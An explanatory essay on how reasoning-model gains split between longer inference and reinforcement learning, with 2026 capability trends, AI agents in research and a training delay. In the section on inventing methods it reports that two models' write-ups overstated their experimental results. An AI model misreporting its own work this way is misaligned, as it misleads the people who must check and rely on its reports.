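The ideal test would compare the same model before and after its reasoning training. Outsiders rarely have both versions, so Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was its base model. He plotted accuracy against output tokens on a logarithmic scale. Sonnet 3.7's results at different lengths lay close to a straight line, and Sonnet 3.5 was slightly below it. The gap between the two models at equal length is the direct gain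 from training. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's. The AIME figure is the least reliable, because the base model scored so close to zero that a straight line probably doesn't fit there. Ord found that a curve would attribute slightly more of the improvement to training, but training's share would still be much the smaller one.

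Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, whose data he used, had credited training and longer answers about equally. They measured the effect of training with Sonnet 3.7's reasoning switched off. Even then, it wrote about twice as much as the older model, so their figure for training includes some benefit from longer answers.

Both methods credit training and inference compute separately, though the two worked together. Sonnet 3.7 could use 30 times as many tokens productively because training had taught it to. If Anthropic had let the older model write 30 times as much, it would probably have repeated itself or lost track of the problem. Ord's comparison is good evidence that the new abilities took a lot of inference compute to use, but it doesn't show that more chips would have produced them without better training.

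### How far reinforcement learning can go

Ord also estimates that a developer needs about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

The estimate starts with OpenAI's two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord rounds this to half the slope for inference, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Using 16.5 points exactly would give a factor of about 4,300, so the result is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts.

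Ord checked the rule against later models. A chart for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, extends the training curve, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as training increases 10,000-fold. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 in turn needed about a third as many as o3. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but Ord infers this increase from the rule, so the GPT-5 comparison is not an independent test.

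#### Why it was cheap at first

Even with such poor returns, reinforcement learning was worthwhile while it used little compute. The table shows what happens when a developer increases that compute tenfold but keeps pre-training, the first stage of training, at one unit.

| Reinforcement learning before (units) | Total training before | Total training after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
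| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

In each row, the developer gains as much as it would from using about three times as many reasoning tokens. At first this raises the total cost of training by 9%, but once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, it raises the total to 5.5 times what it was.

In 2025 The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* described an Epoch AI analysis of how much further developers could scale up reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training had taken about 6 × 10^23 operations, while the largest training runs exceeded 10^26. Compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and at that pace a developer could close the gap in 7 to 11 months. Epoch AI expected growth to slow afterwards to about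 fourfold a year. By July 2025 a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

Ord concluded in November 2025 that there might be "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5 before cheap expansion ended. He estimated that matching the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which no developer could afford.

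Growth of fourfold a year would still add about ten points a year on a test like the AIME, at 16.5 points per tenfold increase. More training can also reduce total compute use if customers use the model enough. In the third row of the table, the developer adds nine units of training and cuts the tokens needed for a given result by about two-thirds. This reduces total compute use if inference would otherwise have taken more than about 13.5 units, or nearly seven times the original training run. A popular model could pass that threshold, since companies such as OpenAI use about half of their compute for inference, and final training runs take a minority of the rest.

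#### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks that a model can already solve. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. Ord found a version of the o1 chart that labels the relative amounts of compute, which confirms the hundredfold range, but the figure still relies on a few points from one company.

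Epoch AI's stronger objection is that reinforcement learning methods improve. In one study, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from each increase in compute. If developers doubled the slope on OpenAI's chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning would improve results as much as a hundredfold increase in inference. The study used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not carry over to models of that scale. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning in its early reasoning models, when it was a small part of the cost. Since then, developers have put much of their effort into new subjects and better practice tasks, which charts of mathematics scores do not capture.

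### Do the 2026 models bear Ord out?

Progress in AI capabilities has not slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. That gap equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports that the new record beat the earlier trend. A week later, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2.

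The index doesn't show how much of the rise came from longer reasoning, but other evidence suggests the models themselves improved. In the UK study, newer models solved more tasks, often with fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that models are getting better at problems they must solve without writing intermediate steps, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause.

Ord's description of the first reasoning models still looks sound, and the cost of setting new records has kept rising, as he would expect. His concern that developers were losing the ability to turn compute into better models has not come true so far. His specific forecast is harder to judge, because he allowed for another jump or two and developers don't publish how much reinforcement learning they use.

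Steady growth on the index has also required rapidly growing inputs. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, so slower growth in chip supply could still slow improvement in the models.

Progress at Anthropic may even have accelerated. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, placed staff at the company for 11 weeks in autumn 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4.

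METR suggested two explanations for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

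### AI agents as researchers

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, inference capacity now contributes directly to research, because the agents that write code and run experiments need chips. R&D World reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, and that the company's engineers were delivering eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share-sale filing, the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and it warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails.

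More code doesn't mean equally faster progress, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI multiplies labour (work by both people and AI) by eight, progress is only 3.1 times as fast if research compute stays the same, but eight times as fast if compute also grows eightfold.

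Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Some of the acceleration METR credited to AI would then have come from extra chips, and he puts AI's own share below 50%. Under the formula, labour contributes 55% of the gain in logarithmic terms when labour and compute grow by the same factor. Applied to METR's 80%, that would leave 44% for AI labour.

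One could still credit AI with the extra compute if Anthropic bought it only because AI had made its researchers more productive. The conclusion for data centres is the same either way, because a developer gets much less from extra agents if it doesn't also add chips for experiments. Agents and experiments also compete for chips, so running more agents can slow research if they produce more ideas than the remaining compute can test.

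#### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

AI can partly relieve a shortage of experimental compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every test, ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

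If that advantage held across a whole laboratory, it would be like having 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would then be about 45% faster. But eight tasks are a small sample, and choosing experiments for a set question is only part of research.

Models did much worse when they had to invent something. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which two models tried to develop a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it.

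In an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with *TasteVal*. An agent can be very good at finding the quickest test of an idea and still fail to produce the idea that matters, however many attempts it makes. Overstated results create more work, because people must check the agent's claims, which it produces much faster than they can read.

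The evidence so far suggests that more inference capacity can speed up AI research with people still involved, but it doesn't show that a developer could replace its researchers by running more copies of a model.

### What a six-week delay would change

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

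The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

A small effect is plausible because final training runs use a minority of research compute. While a final run is delayed, researchers can keep testing ideas, which may improve the model they train. Other developers also continue their work. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not from observation, so its precision depends on assumptions about how much each part of research matters.

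It also concerns the timing of one run, not the amount of compute. Anthropic keeps its chips during the delay and can use them for experiments or customers. Losing a large part of its capacity for a year could slow progress much more, because the company would have to run fewer experiments, use fewer agents or sell less, and lower sales would leave less money for later research.
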